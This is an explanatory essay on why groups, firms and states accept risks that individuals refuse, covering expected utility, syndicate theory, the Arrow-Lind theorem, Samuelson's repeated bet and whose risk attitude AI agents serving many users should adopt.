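# Why states and organisations accept risks that individuals refuse, and what this means for decisions about AI

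## How risk attitudes are described for a person, a company and a state

A risk attitude is a decision-maker's willingness to accept a gamble in place of a sure thing. Economists and philosophers developed the idea for individuals, mostly using bets on money, and then applied it to companies, governments and committees. It fits groups imperfectly, because a group may take a gamble that each of its members would refuse alone, or refuse one that they would accept.

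Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are a current example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and acknowledged that people inside the organisation share the concern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The company still releases models, and it told investors that a steady run of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). Few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of dying in return for a block of shares, and this is probably true of AI executives too.

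Amodei's estimate covers AI as a whole, whoever builds it, rather than Anthropic's next model specifically, which explains part of the puzzle. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that declining to build the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave authoritarian powers to build it, so stopping would be a gamble too. This argument may be sound or self-serving, but judging it requires separating several things that "willing to take risks" can mean.

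### One small gamble, worked through

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how desirable it is to the person choosing. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Under the theory, the person prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the utilities only describe the person's preferences and need not match anything the person feels.

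A bet on a fair coin that pays $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails has an average payoff of $50. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, so they would rather have $50 than take the bet, and they might accept a smaller sure amount instead. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person values as much as the gamble, and the risk premium is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent.

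Calculating the certainty equivalent and risk premium requires a utility function. A convenient one is u(x) = −e^(−x/R), where x is the money won or lost and R is the person's risk tolerance in dollars. The curve flattens as x rises, so losing a dollar matters more than gaining one. If R is $1,000, winning $200 has a utility of −0.819 and losing $100 has a utility of −1.105, for an average of −0.962. (The minus signs don't matter, since only the ranking counts.) A sure gain of $38.79 has the same utility as the coin toss, so that is the certainty equivalent. The risk premium is $11.21, the difference between $38.79 and the toss's expected value of $50. This person accepts the toss because its certainty equivalent is above zero.

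Risk tolerance is the inverse of absolute risk aversion, a measure that goes back to *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013, a reprint of a 1964 paper). *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) cites a more practical interpretation from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which risk tolerance is roughly the sum r at which someone is indifferent to a 50-50 gamble of winning r or losing r/2. The coin toss here has the same form, so the break-even tolerance should be about $200, and the exact figure for this utility function is $208.

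| Risk tolerance | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | −$35.54 | $85.54 | refuse |
| $200 | −$1.65 | $51.65 | refuse, narrowly |
| $1,000 | $38.79 | $11.21 | accept |
| $1,000,000 | $49.99 | $0.01 | accept |

For small gambles, the risk premium is approximately the variance of the payoff divided by twice the risk tolerance. The variance of the coin toss is 22,500, so at a tolerance of $1,000 the formula gives a premium of $11.25, which differs from the exact premium by four cents. Under this approximation, doubling both payoffs doubles the average payoff but quadruples the premium.

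The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a curve like this cannot represent many people's reasonable preferences about risk, because expected utility theory leaves out a component of practical rationality. Another difficulty is how to treat losses that have no obvious price, such as death. Stefánsson discusses an old example that asks whether any probability of death is low enough that a person would accept it for a chance to win £10. Many people say there is not. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. People who say they would never risk their lives for money, whatever the odds, rarely behave that way, so the argument has to be about the size of the gain and of the risk, and a ten per cent risk is far larger than that of crossing a street.

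### Reading an attitude off a group's choices

Whether a company can have a risk attitude in the same sense as a person depends on what utility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes realists, who hold that utility corresponds to something in the world, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who hold that it is merely a convenient way to represent preferences. A company has no feelings or desires of its own for a realist to measure, though the people in it do. On the formalist view, the company can still have such an attitude, provided its choices are orderly enough to fit a utility function.

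Analysts disagree about whose preferences a firm's utility function should reflect, and Smith describes three practices. Some analysts interview the manager in charge of the decision and use that manager's risk tolerance; one rule of thumb for oil exploration sets it at a quarter of the unit's annual budget. Others interview the top executives and write one utility function for the whole firm, which takes literally the legal notion of a corporation as a "fictitious individual". Howard's interviews of this kind typically produced a risk tolerance near one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. Finance theorists instead start from the shareholders' preferences, and usually conclude that the firm should maximise its market value and be neutral towards risks peculiar to it.

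These methods can give very different estimates for the same firm. Managers in one company often differ in their tolerance for risk, so one division may reject an investment that another would make. Researchers who estimated risk tolerance from oil and gas companies' actual investments got much smaller figures than executives gave in interviews. A statement like "large companies are tolerant of risk" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of these quantities it refers to.

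The decision rule also matters. Suppose three committee members have risk tolerances of $100, $200 and $1,000, and a single coin toss will give each of them the full gamble above, a gain of $200 or a loss of $100. Under majority vote, they refuse by two to one. If any member can commit the others, they accept. If they average their certainty equivalents, which Smith's framework permits, the result is 53 cents, so they narrowly accept. The members, odds and stakes are the same under each rule, so an observer who saw only the committee's decision would learn little about any member's appetite for risk.

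Beliefs about the odds can mislead an observer just as badly. If the person with a tolerance of $100, who refuses the fair coin, is told that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the certainty equivalent rises from −$35.54 to $9.41. The person now accepts because of optimism about the odds, but an observer would see the same choice from someone ten times as tolerant who thinks the coin is fair. Smith separates beliefs from risk tolerance by assuming that shareholders and managers agree on the probabilities. This is a sensible assumption for a model, though it is often false in practice.

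In principle, we can use theorems to work out both a decision-maker's utilities and its probabilities from its preferences over a wide range of gambles, if those preferences satisfy certain conditions. With a person, one could fix the probabilities by offering a bet on a coin that everyone agrees is fair. But a board facing a new technology makes only a handful of large decisions, none of them repeated under controlled conditions, and these provide far too little evidence to separate its utilities from its probabilities.

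Stefánsson, following the economist Frank Knight, reserves "risk" for cases where the chooser can act as if the probabilities were known, like the 1 in 37 chance of a number at European roulette. Someone betting on a football match has to rely on judgement, which Knight called "uncertainty". With new technologies, there may also be possible outcomes that nobody has thought of. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe rest on judgement too, so two informed people can differ widely without either having made a calculation error.

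Anthropic's IPO filing shows how hard it is to tell what a company believes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes the company's admission that model capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures. That does not sound optimistic, but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves in court, so the length and gravity of the list are weak evidence of what the leadership expects. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business.

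### Who decides, who bears the loss, who gains

So far the person choosing has also been the person who wins or loses, but outside the casino these are often different people. Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, built a method around three parties: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, adds that one person can hold several of these roles and that some combinations are ethically problematic. The obvious worry is a decision-maker who benefits from the risk without being exposed to it.

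Any collective gamble raises the questions of who decides, who bears the loss, and who gains. A woman who puts her savings into her own restaurant does all three. When a government builds a dam, ministers decide, villages downstream bear the risk of flooding, and cities get the electricity.

The answers are more complicated for Anthropic. Under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, while a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

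Investors gain if the business succeeds, and so do customers and perhaps a great many other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic's shareholders and does not count the harm its products could do to everyone else. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. They come from AI at large, so they don't measure the harm from Anthropic's products, but his distinction between losses to shareholders and losses to others still holds. Nolan reports that the company itself doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and any loss beyond what insurers and the company can pay stays with the victims.

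The same questions distinguish taking a risk from imposing one. A pedestrian who crosses the road for £10 takes a risk, while an oncoming driver imposes one on the pedestrian. An unqualified right not to be put at risk without consent would rule out driving and most of modern technology, although Steigleder grants in *Risk and Rights* that such a right seems at first to follow from the right not to be harmed. The practical dispute is over which imposed risks are acceptable, and a decision-maker's willingness to risk her own life has no bearing on whether she may risk anyone else's. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) describes a further difficulty with AI, which is that people can depend on someone else's choices about a system and suffer if that person neglects a responsibility to them.

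It also matters whether losses arrive separately or together. A risk is independent if knowing the outcome for one person or decision doesn't help predict the outcome for another. A common risk strikes everyone at once, so it doesn't average out across the group. Suppose 1,000 people each run a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of death. On average one dies, there is a 37% chance that nobody does, and the chance of more than five deaths is below 1 in 1,000. If the same people instead share a 1-in-1,000 chance of all dying in one accident, the average is still one death. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, professional risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is. If badness is simply the number of deaths, the two cases carry the same risk by this definition, although the chance that everyone dies is 1 in 1,000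 in the second and almost zero in the first.

### What an individual "cannot" risk

People sometimes explain the risks that groups take by saying that an individual could not take them. "Could not" has at least three meanings here, and only one has much to do with risk tolerance.

An individual may lack the means to take a risk that a company takes. Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments from Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, with $141 billion raised from investors and $131 billion still on hand. A private researcher with the same beliefs and willingness to take risks as Anthropic's board could not train a frontier model without that kind of money and computing power. Their different actions are therefore not evidence that their attitudes to risk differ.

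An individual may also refuse a gamble because they could not survive the loss. A 50-50 gamble of winning $1 million or losing $500,000 has an average payoff of $250,000, but most households would be foolish to take it because losing would ruin them. For a company with $6 billion in equity, Howard's one-sixth ratio implies a risk tolerance of $1 billion, and the risk premium on the same gamble is about $281. This is a real difference in tolerance, and it is the one that grows when a gamble is divided among many people. But it applies only to losses the company can survive, so a large balance sheet doesn't help if the bad outcome kills everyone, including the shareholders and staff.

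Finally, the law may allow one party to take a risk and forbid another. A state can conscript soldiers or test a nuclear weapon, but a citizen who tried either would go to prison. A climber may go up a cliff without a rope, but an employer who ordered staff to do so would probably break safety law. Legal permission does not show that a risk is worth taking, or that the people who authorised it would have accepted the same odds for themselves.

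## Why a group can accept a gamble that each member would refuse

When people split a gamble, each person's stake shrinks, and the cost to each of bearing the risk shrinks even faster. Economists call this risk spreading. It can lead a group to accept a gamble that every member would refuse alone, without anyone becoming more reckless or optimistic.

### Splitting one gamble

Suppose n people, each with risk tolerance t, take equal shares of a gamble with variance v. Dividing every payoff by n divides the variance by n², so the small-gamble formula from earlier (variance over twice the tolerance) gives each person a premium of about v/(2n²t). The n premiums add up to about v/(2nt). Doubling the group therefore halves the total premium without changing the average payoff of the whole gamble.

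Sharpe and Tani note in *Size Matters* that a larger group also dilutes each member's reward, which by itself weakens the incentive to take risks. But in a group of n people, the reward per person shrinks as 1/n, while the risk premium per person shrinks as 1/n², so a large enough group will accept a gamble whose average payoff is positive.

A 50-50 gamble of winning $3 million or losing $2 million has an average payoff of $500,000. A single person with the exponential utility function used earlier and a risk tolerance of $100,000 would still pay up to $1.93 million to avoid it, almost the entire possible loss.

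| People sharing | Each wins or loses | Group's certainty equivalent | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3,000,000 or $2,000,000 | −$1,930,685 | refuse |
| 10 | $300,000 or $200,000 | −$1,313,568 | refuse |
| 60 | $50,000 or $33,333 | −$6,426 | refuse, narrowly |
| 61 | $49,180 or $32,787 | $1,435 | accept |
| 100 | $30,000 or $20,000 | $190,702 | accept |
| 1,000 | $3,000 or $2,000 | $468,753 | accept |
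| 1,000,000 | $3 or $2 | $499,969 | accept |

The group accepts from 61 members on. (The small-gamble formula gives 63, because a loss of over $30,000 is still large for someone with a tolerance of $100,000.)

Sharing helps the group in this example because the total loss stays at $2 million however many people share it. All 61 people win or lose together on one coin, so the chance of losing $2 million is still one half. The risk does not average out as it does in an insurance pool, where many separate losses partly cancel. If each new member brought another $2 million loss on the same coin, adding members would not help.

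Spreading the risk also can't make a gamble acceptable if it loses money on average. If the members are risk-averse, agree on the odds and have other income unrelated to the outcome, spreading can reduce the total risk premium towards zero but never below it. Something else must explain why such a group takes a bet with a negative average payoff.

### Groups that act like one bold person

Equal shares work badly in real groups, which contain both cautious and bold people. Suppose the three committee members from earlier, with tolerances of $100, $200 and $1,000, could share a single coin toss that wins $1,200 or loses $600. A person taking the toss alone would need a tolerance of about $1,247, so all three would refuse. With equal shares, each would win $400 or lose $200, which requires a tolerance of about $416, so two of the three would still refuse.

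They can do better by sharing in proportion to their tolerances. A member with share s and tolerance t bears a premium of about s²v/(2t), and the total premium is lowest when each share is proportional to t. The most risk-tolerant member then takes 77% of the toss, and the others take 15% and 8%. Now all three accept, with certainty equivalents of $8.13, $1.63 and $0.81. These add up to $10.57, the same value that a single person with a tolerance of $1,300 would assign to the whole toss.

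The $1,300 equals the sum of the three tolerances because of a general result about groups. The economist Robert Wilson studied "syndicates", groups that make a common decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), he showed that, in a special case, a syndicate acts like an individual whose preferences and probabilities are compounded from those of its members. In his 1968 theory of syndicates, the group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances when every member has a constant risk tolerance, which is the exponential case. As Smith notes, the proportional shares are then best for gambles of any size.

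Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, describe a wider class of groups for which this works. Each member's risk tolerance must be linear in wealth, a + bw, with the same slope b for everyone, though a can differ. Economists call utility functions of this kind HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion). A slope of zero gives exponential utility, and a slope of one gives logarithmic utility. The group then behaves like one person whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' a's plus b times their total wealth.

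In their opening example, three oil companies have a chance to buy a drilling lease. If the companies' utilities belong to this class and they agree on the odds, they can decide whether to buy before agreeing on how to divide the costs and revenues, because the group would rank the available gambles in the same order under every efficient division.

For other utility functions, the sum of members' risk tolerances is still a reasonable guide. *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) proves that an approximate group decision-maker exists under more general preferences if members share the same beliefs and prices don't affect how income is distributed. This decision-maker's risk tolerance equals the sum of the individual tolerances, measured at a risk-free level of consumption.

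Group decisions are harder to analyse when members disagree about the odds. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected Wilson's main result on this point, showing that fixed percentage shares are sufficient but not necessary for a group with differing beliefs to act as a syndicate. Pratt and Zeckhauser find that when beliefs differ, only groups with constant risk tolerances remain well behaved. In these groups, members bet against each other where they disagree, and the group acts on a blend of their probabilities that gives more weight to members with higher risk tolerance.

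For example, suppose one member has a tolerance of $300 and puts the chance of success at 80%, while another has a tolerance of $100 and puts it at 20%. The formula gives a group probability of 67%, compared with 50% if they had equal tolerances. If the more risk-tolerant members are also more optimistic, as seems plausible for people who start risky ventures, the group will have both their appetite for risk and much of their optimism.

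### Groups that accept a lottery over rejected gambles

Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that every group outside the HARA class, at almost any starting level of wealth, would accept some lottery over gambles that it would reject individually. They call this a "Horror", an acronym for "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects". They assume that any departure from the status quo needs unanimous consent, and that the members will make any deal that benefits them all.

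Their analogy is a couple planning a holiday. One loves tennis in the Bahamas and the other loves shopping in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip, so they can't agree on either. But if each values their favourite trip at 3, the other's trip at −1 and staying at home at 0, a coin flip has an expected value of 1 for each of them. Both therefore prefer the flip to staying at home, although it will certainly send them on a trip that one of them would have vetoed.

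The reason is subtler when the payoffs are money, because the members can compensate each other, but people with differently shaped utility curves still benefit from different kinds of gamble. The group can divide each gamble to favour the member who benefits most from it, then choose between the gambles at random to balance the benefits among members. An individual who obeyed expected utility theory would never want this, because if two gambles are each worse than not gambling, a random choice between them is also worse.

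On the formalist view described earlier, a group has a risk attitude if its choices fit a utility function. In a group outside the HARA class, which of two gambles is better can depend on how the members would divide them, so there may be no single ranking for a utility function to represent. There would then be no general answer to how risk-averse the group is, even if every member has a definite attitude to risk.

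How much this matters in practice is unclear. One of Smith's examples has three investors whose risk tolerances respond differently to wealth, so they fall outside the class. Once they have traded for the shares they prefer, they value a 50-50 chance of $5 million or nothing at $2.146 million to $2.148 million. A disagreement of $2,000 is unlikely to cause much strange behaviour, though Smith did not choose the investors to be extreme. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge that bizarre choices may be rare.

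They also prove that a group will never accept two independent gambles together if it would reject each separately, provided that the members divide each gamble on its own and every member is "proper". A person is proper if, having rejected each of two independent gambles, they would still reject one after being forced to take the other. The anomaly therefore concerns choosing at random between bad gambles, and adding a second bad project to the first can't lead such a group to accept both.

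### The Arrow-Lind theorem

A government can spread a gamble over millions of taxpayers. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1974), a reprint of a 1970 article, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind asked whether a government should therefore treat risk differently from a private investor. Private investors value risky projects less, usually by applying a higher discount rate, the annual rate at which they reduce future payoffs to compare them with money today. Arrow and Lind concluded that when the public bears the risk, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, 1979).

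Their argument relies on dividing each project among many people. Later writers often confuse this with the state owning many projects whose results average out, which the argument does not require. With a million taxpayers, the gamble in the table has a total risk premium of about $31, which is negligible against the average gain of $500,000.

Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, give a short proof. Let Z be the project's net return and x a taxpayer's income without it. When n is large, splitting Z equally among n taxpayers changes each one's expected utility by about 1/n times the average of u′(x) × Z, where u′(x) is the value of an extra dollar at income x. If Z is independent of x, this average equals the average of u′(x) times the average of Z. Since u′(x) is always positive, the taxpayer gains exactly when the average of Z is positive, regardless of how risky the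 project is.

Foldes and Rees list the conditions for Arrow and Lind's result. The government must take all of the project's benefits, pay all of its costs and pass the net amount on through taxes. The returns must be independent of each person's other income, and each person's share must become negligible as the population grows. Arrow and Lind formally proved the result for identical taxpayers, but said it holds more widely if the shares become small enough.

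Arrow and Lind's theorem depends heavily on the government paying all the costs. Suppose a dam has a 1-in-10 chance of a flood that costs each of 1,000 households downstream $100,000, and everyone has a risk tolerance of $100,000. If the households bear the loss themselves, their risk premiums total $5.86 million, on top of an average loss of $10 million. If the state compensates them in full and collects the money from 50 million taxpayers, each taxpayer pays $2 after a flood and the total premium is about $90. A government that could compensate the households but doesn't cannot use the theorem to justify ignoring the risk. Arrow and Lind acknowledged that full compensation was unrealistic.

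Each person's share of the risk also doesn't shrink when a project has to grow with the population. Foldes and Rees give the example of an electricity grid. If the stakes grow in proportion to n, the variance grows with n² and the total premium grows with n, so the premium per person stays the same. Pure public goods are another exception, since one person's benefit doesn't get smaller when others benefit too.

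Spreading a risk works when people have other income, but *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Magill, 1984) describes a more surprising exception, in which a project is everyone's only source of income. If utility is logarithmic and returns are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm, each person values a share at about 12% below its average payoff, however many people share the project.

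### Taxes and the business cycle

Foldes and Rees's main objection is that governments distribute a project's returns by changing tax rates or public spending, whereas the theorem assumes fixed payments, like a dividend. If a successful dam lets the state cut income tax, people with higher incomes that year gain more. The dam's effect on someone's income then depends on that income, even if the dam's returns are unrelated to anyone's pre-tax earnings.

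Foldes and Rees conclude that, apart from some special cases they find unappealing, the theorem applies only if the project's income is untaxed and the government keeps none of it for public spending. Few projects would meet these conditions. Irrigation, for example, raises farmers' incomes, which are taxed. Foldes and Rees judged the circumstances in which the theorem applies to be "extremely restricted".

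That conclusion is a fair reading of the proof, but it doesn't show that the cost of risk is large when the conditions fail. The conditions were sufficient for the cost to be negligible, so if one fails, the cost could be small or large. Foldes and Rees also note that the tax system could make a project pay more when people's incomes are low, in which case ignoring the link between its returns and their incomes would undervalue the project.

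Projects that move with national income are a more serious problem, because the cost of their risk can be calculated and part of it remains however many taxpayers share the project. If a taxpayer's income is y, adding a share z/n of a project raises the variance of that income by 2cov(y, z)/n + v/n², where the covariance, cov(y, z), measures how far the two move together. Dividing by 2t and adding up over n similar taxpayers gives a total premium of cov(y, z)/t + v/(2nt). Only the second term falls as n grows.

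The earlier gamble, in which a million taxpayers share a gain of $3 million or a loss of $2 million, might pay off in booms, when each taxpayer earns $5,000 more than average, and fail in slumps, when each earns $5,000 less. The premium would then rise from $31 to about $125,000, a quarter of the average gain, and adding another million taxpayers would leave it almost unchanged. If incomes swung by more than about $20,000 each way, the taxpayers should refuse the gamble. With swings of $5,000, a gamble that paid off in slumps instead would be worth about $625,000, more than its average payoff. Magill proves a general version of this result for populations whose members differ in income and preferences.

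The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives an example in which insurance value makes flood defences worth buying despite an average loss. A farmer can buy defences that bring a net gain of £350 if there is a flood, which has a 20% chance, and a net loss of £100 if there isn't. The average result is a loss of £10. But the gain comes when the farmer's income has dropped from £5,000 to £4,000, so for a farmer with a standard degree of risk aversion, the defences are worth about £1.60 more than doing nothing.

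In *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Baumstark and Gollier (2014) accept the theorem for projects that are independent of the wider economy and have widely dispersed benefits. They object that governments used it to justify low discount rates for risky public projects in general. They call this a "fallacious interpretation" and think it helped to expand the public sector in several western countries. Gollier (2025) points out in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* that the original article stated the independence condition explicitly, so Arrow and Lind are not entirely to blame.

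The beta in that title is the percentage change in a project's net benefit when national consumption changes by 1%. According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires public projects to use a discount rate adjusted for beta. The French rate for short-term projects is 1.2% plus 2% times the beta, so €100 of benefit ten years away counts as €89 today if it is independent of the economy and €73 if its beta is one. Most governments use a single rate for all projects. In Gollier's model, if everyone did so, society would lose the equivalent of 15% to 45% of consumption, depending on the rate. The model includes rare economic disasters and relies heavily on calibration, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

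However, a single discount rate for all projects may work better than a theoretically correct risk adjustment if the people who want a project get to estimate its beta. Norway adjusted for risk between 1997 and 2012, then stopped after an official report warned that discretion over each project's risk could let interested parties bias the analysis. Gollier also mentions lobbying in France by sectors with high betas.

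It is also not obvious that the state spreads risk best, since a company with many small shareholders can divide a gamble into small stakes too. *Institutional Economics Meets the Cost of Capital* adds that private investors usually have limited liability and can sell their stake, while taxpayers have neither protection.

### When the extra boldness is justified

Despite these objections, a group has good reason to be bolder than its members about a loss of money if it actually divides the loss among them, each share is small compared with the member's other wealth, and the outcome is unrelated to the member's other income. For example, a town is probably right to pay for repairs to its vehicles instead of insuring them, even if every resident sensibly insures their own car.

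Spreading a risk depends on how many people share the loss, which can be very different from how many make the decision. If sixty-one officials approve a gamble whose losses fall on one village, they share the responsibility, but the village's risk premium stays the same. An AI company's investors can split the loss from a failed $2 million project into shares too small for any of them to notice. This gives them a reason to tolerate financial risk but not a risk of deaths, because deaths can't be divided into small shares.

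## When one AI model makes the same choice for millions of users

An AI model that advises millions of people faces similar gambles over and over. Each user gets one outcome, while the developer sees the average across all users, which may be almost certain to be good. Each new user adds another gamble, so this differs from dividing one gamble among many people. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether repeating a bet can make it acceptable to someone who would refuse it once.

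### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, a short paper from 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues the coin toss used earlier, which wins $200 or loses $100. One of them refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such tosses. He would gain $5,000 on average from a hundred tosses, and would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer, which has about a 1 in 2,300 chance.

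Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. If the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach, then after 99 tosses he would refuse the last one, however the others had gone. A hundred tosses are therefore worse for him than 99. By the same argument, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. If he maximises expected utility, he must refuse the whole sequence.

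Under an exponential utility function with a constant risk tolerance of $200, one toss has a certainty equivalent of −$1.65. The certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up under this function, so a hundred tosses are worth about −$165. A person with this utility function would pay about $165 to avoid the hundred tosses, even though they have a 99.96% chance of not losing money, because the function gives so much weight to rare large losses.

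Samuelson replied that a high chance of coming out ahead is not enough. Someone who always picks the option more likely to leave them better off would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning $1 million and a 49% chance of losing $1 million. That rule can also lead someone to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. He thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the stakes, winning $2 or losing $1 on each. The person with a tolerance of $200 would value that series at about $49.

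The theorem depends on the colleague refusing the toss at every level of wealth he could reach. Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote that a long sequence might be acceptable if the colleague would take single tosses once he was richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, credits the most general conditions for accepting long sequences to Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*. Those conditions require that the utility lost in bad outcomes has a limit and the utility gained in good ones has none.

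Whelan finds that the usual assumption, that people become less risk-averse as they get richer, doesn't rescue the colleague. With one common utility function, a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses but $1,103 to accept eleven. (Eleven straight losses would cost $1,100, and this function treats ruin as infinitely bad.)

Taking the colleague's own explanation literally works better. Suppose he weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a standard estimate for people. One toss scores 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 = −12.5, so he refuses. Two tosses have a one-in-four chance of winning $400, a one-in-two chance of winning $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200, which scores 37.5, so he accepts. The two choices are consistent as long as he judges the total and doesn't feel each loss as it happens.

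In *Anomalies*, Rabin and Thaler (2001) criticise refusing the single bet, arguing that a utility function curved enough to explain caution over moderate stakes predicts absurd caution over large ones. For example, a person with a constant risk tolerance of $200 would refuse a coin toss that risked $139, however large the prize. So for someone who can afford to lose $100 and expects many such chances in life, the mistake is probably refusing the first toss.

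### Whose caution should an AI agent share?

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) considers similar choices made by AI agents. In her example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral.

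But suppose a designer has to set one policy for a hundred independent emergencies. The certain option saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average. Each risky rescue saves either two more people than the certain one or one fewer, so this is Samuelson's bet with lives instead of money. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer people overall is again about 1 in 2,300.

Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom an AI agent should stand in for. It could act for its user, or for whoever would otherwise have made the decision, and share that person's caution. Or it could act for the developer or regulator, who controls many decisions at once and cares about their combined outcome.

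One argument for the user's standpoint is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so companies and states should let users decide for themselves, perhaps through a risk setting on the product. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that most people are at least moderately risk-averse but that they differ considerably. Another argument is that users may be legally liable for what the product does. German law, for example, holds drivers liable for damage caused by their parking sensors. It seems unfair to make users answer for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases. Users may also be in the car when it crashes, and they have to live with the memory.

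The main argument for the developer's standpoint is that developers do choose for everyone. Thoma imagines a self-driving car that has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. A developer who programmed the car to stay in lane, as those drivers would, would have to ignore about 100 extra deaths.

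Luck also partly determines which users' cars ever face an emergency, which is a reason to hold the company or all users responsible instead of the unlucky few. But deciding from the developer's standpoint gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and it means that some agents will act against the considered judgement of the people they serve.

Thoma argues that a designer can't adopt both the user's and the developer's standpoints, because they sometimes lead to different programming choices. The standard method of AI design, which maximises the expected value of a score, tacitly assumes the developer's standpoint. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* adds that developers have their own stake in the decision, since they may lose their reputation if a reckless user's agent does harm.

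Samuelson's objection applies here too, since being nearly certain to do better in total isn't enough to justify taking the risks for someone who maximises expected utility. Thoma answers that the user and the developer are different agents facing different choices, so neither is inconsistent. That is true, but it doesn't give the user a reason to accept the developer's policy.

In the rescue case there is such a reason. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people at risk has a 25% chance of being saved under the cautious policy and a 37.5% chance under the risky one. Each person either lives or dies, so even a very cautious person should prefer the higher chance. This reasoning does not apply when an AI agent bets each user's own savings. An average gain of $50 does not help the half of users who lost $100, unless someone compensates them from the winners' gains. The developer's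 standpoint is therefore more convincing for rescue and road safety than for managing people's money.

### Copies that fail together

Thoma assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when copies of one model make all the choices. Suppose there are n choices, each with variance v, and every pair of outcomes has correlation c. The variance of their sum is nv + n(n − 1)cv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

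v(c + (1 − c)/n)

As n grows, the second term vanishes but the first stays at vc. However many users there are, the average is never steadier than it would be with 1/c independent choices. For a million of Samuelson's tosses, with an average gain of $50 each, the results are:

| Correlation between outcomes | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent tosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
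| 0 | $0.15 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | $4.75 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | $15.00 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | $47.43 | about 10 |
| 1 | $150.00 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million tosses varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones. The chance of a net loss depends on how the tosses are correlated. If the average roughly follows a bell curve, the chance is about 15%. If the tosses are usually independent but one time in ten they all win or lose together, the chance is 5%, but every user then loses the full $100.

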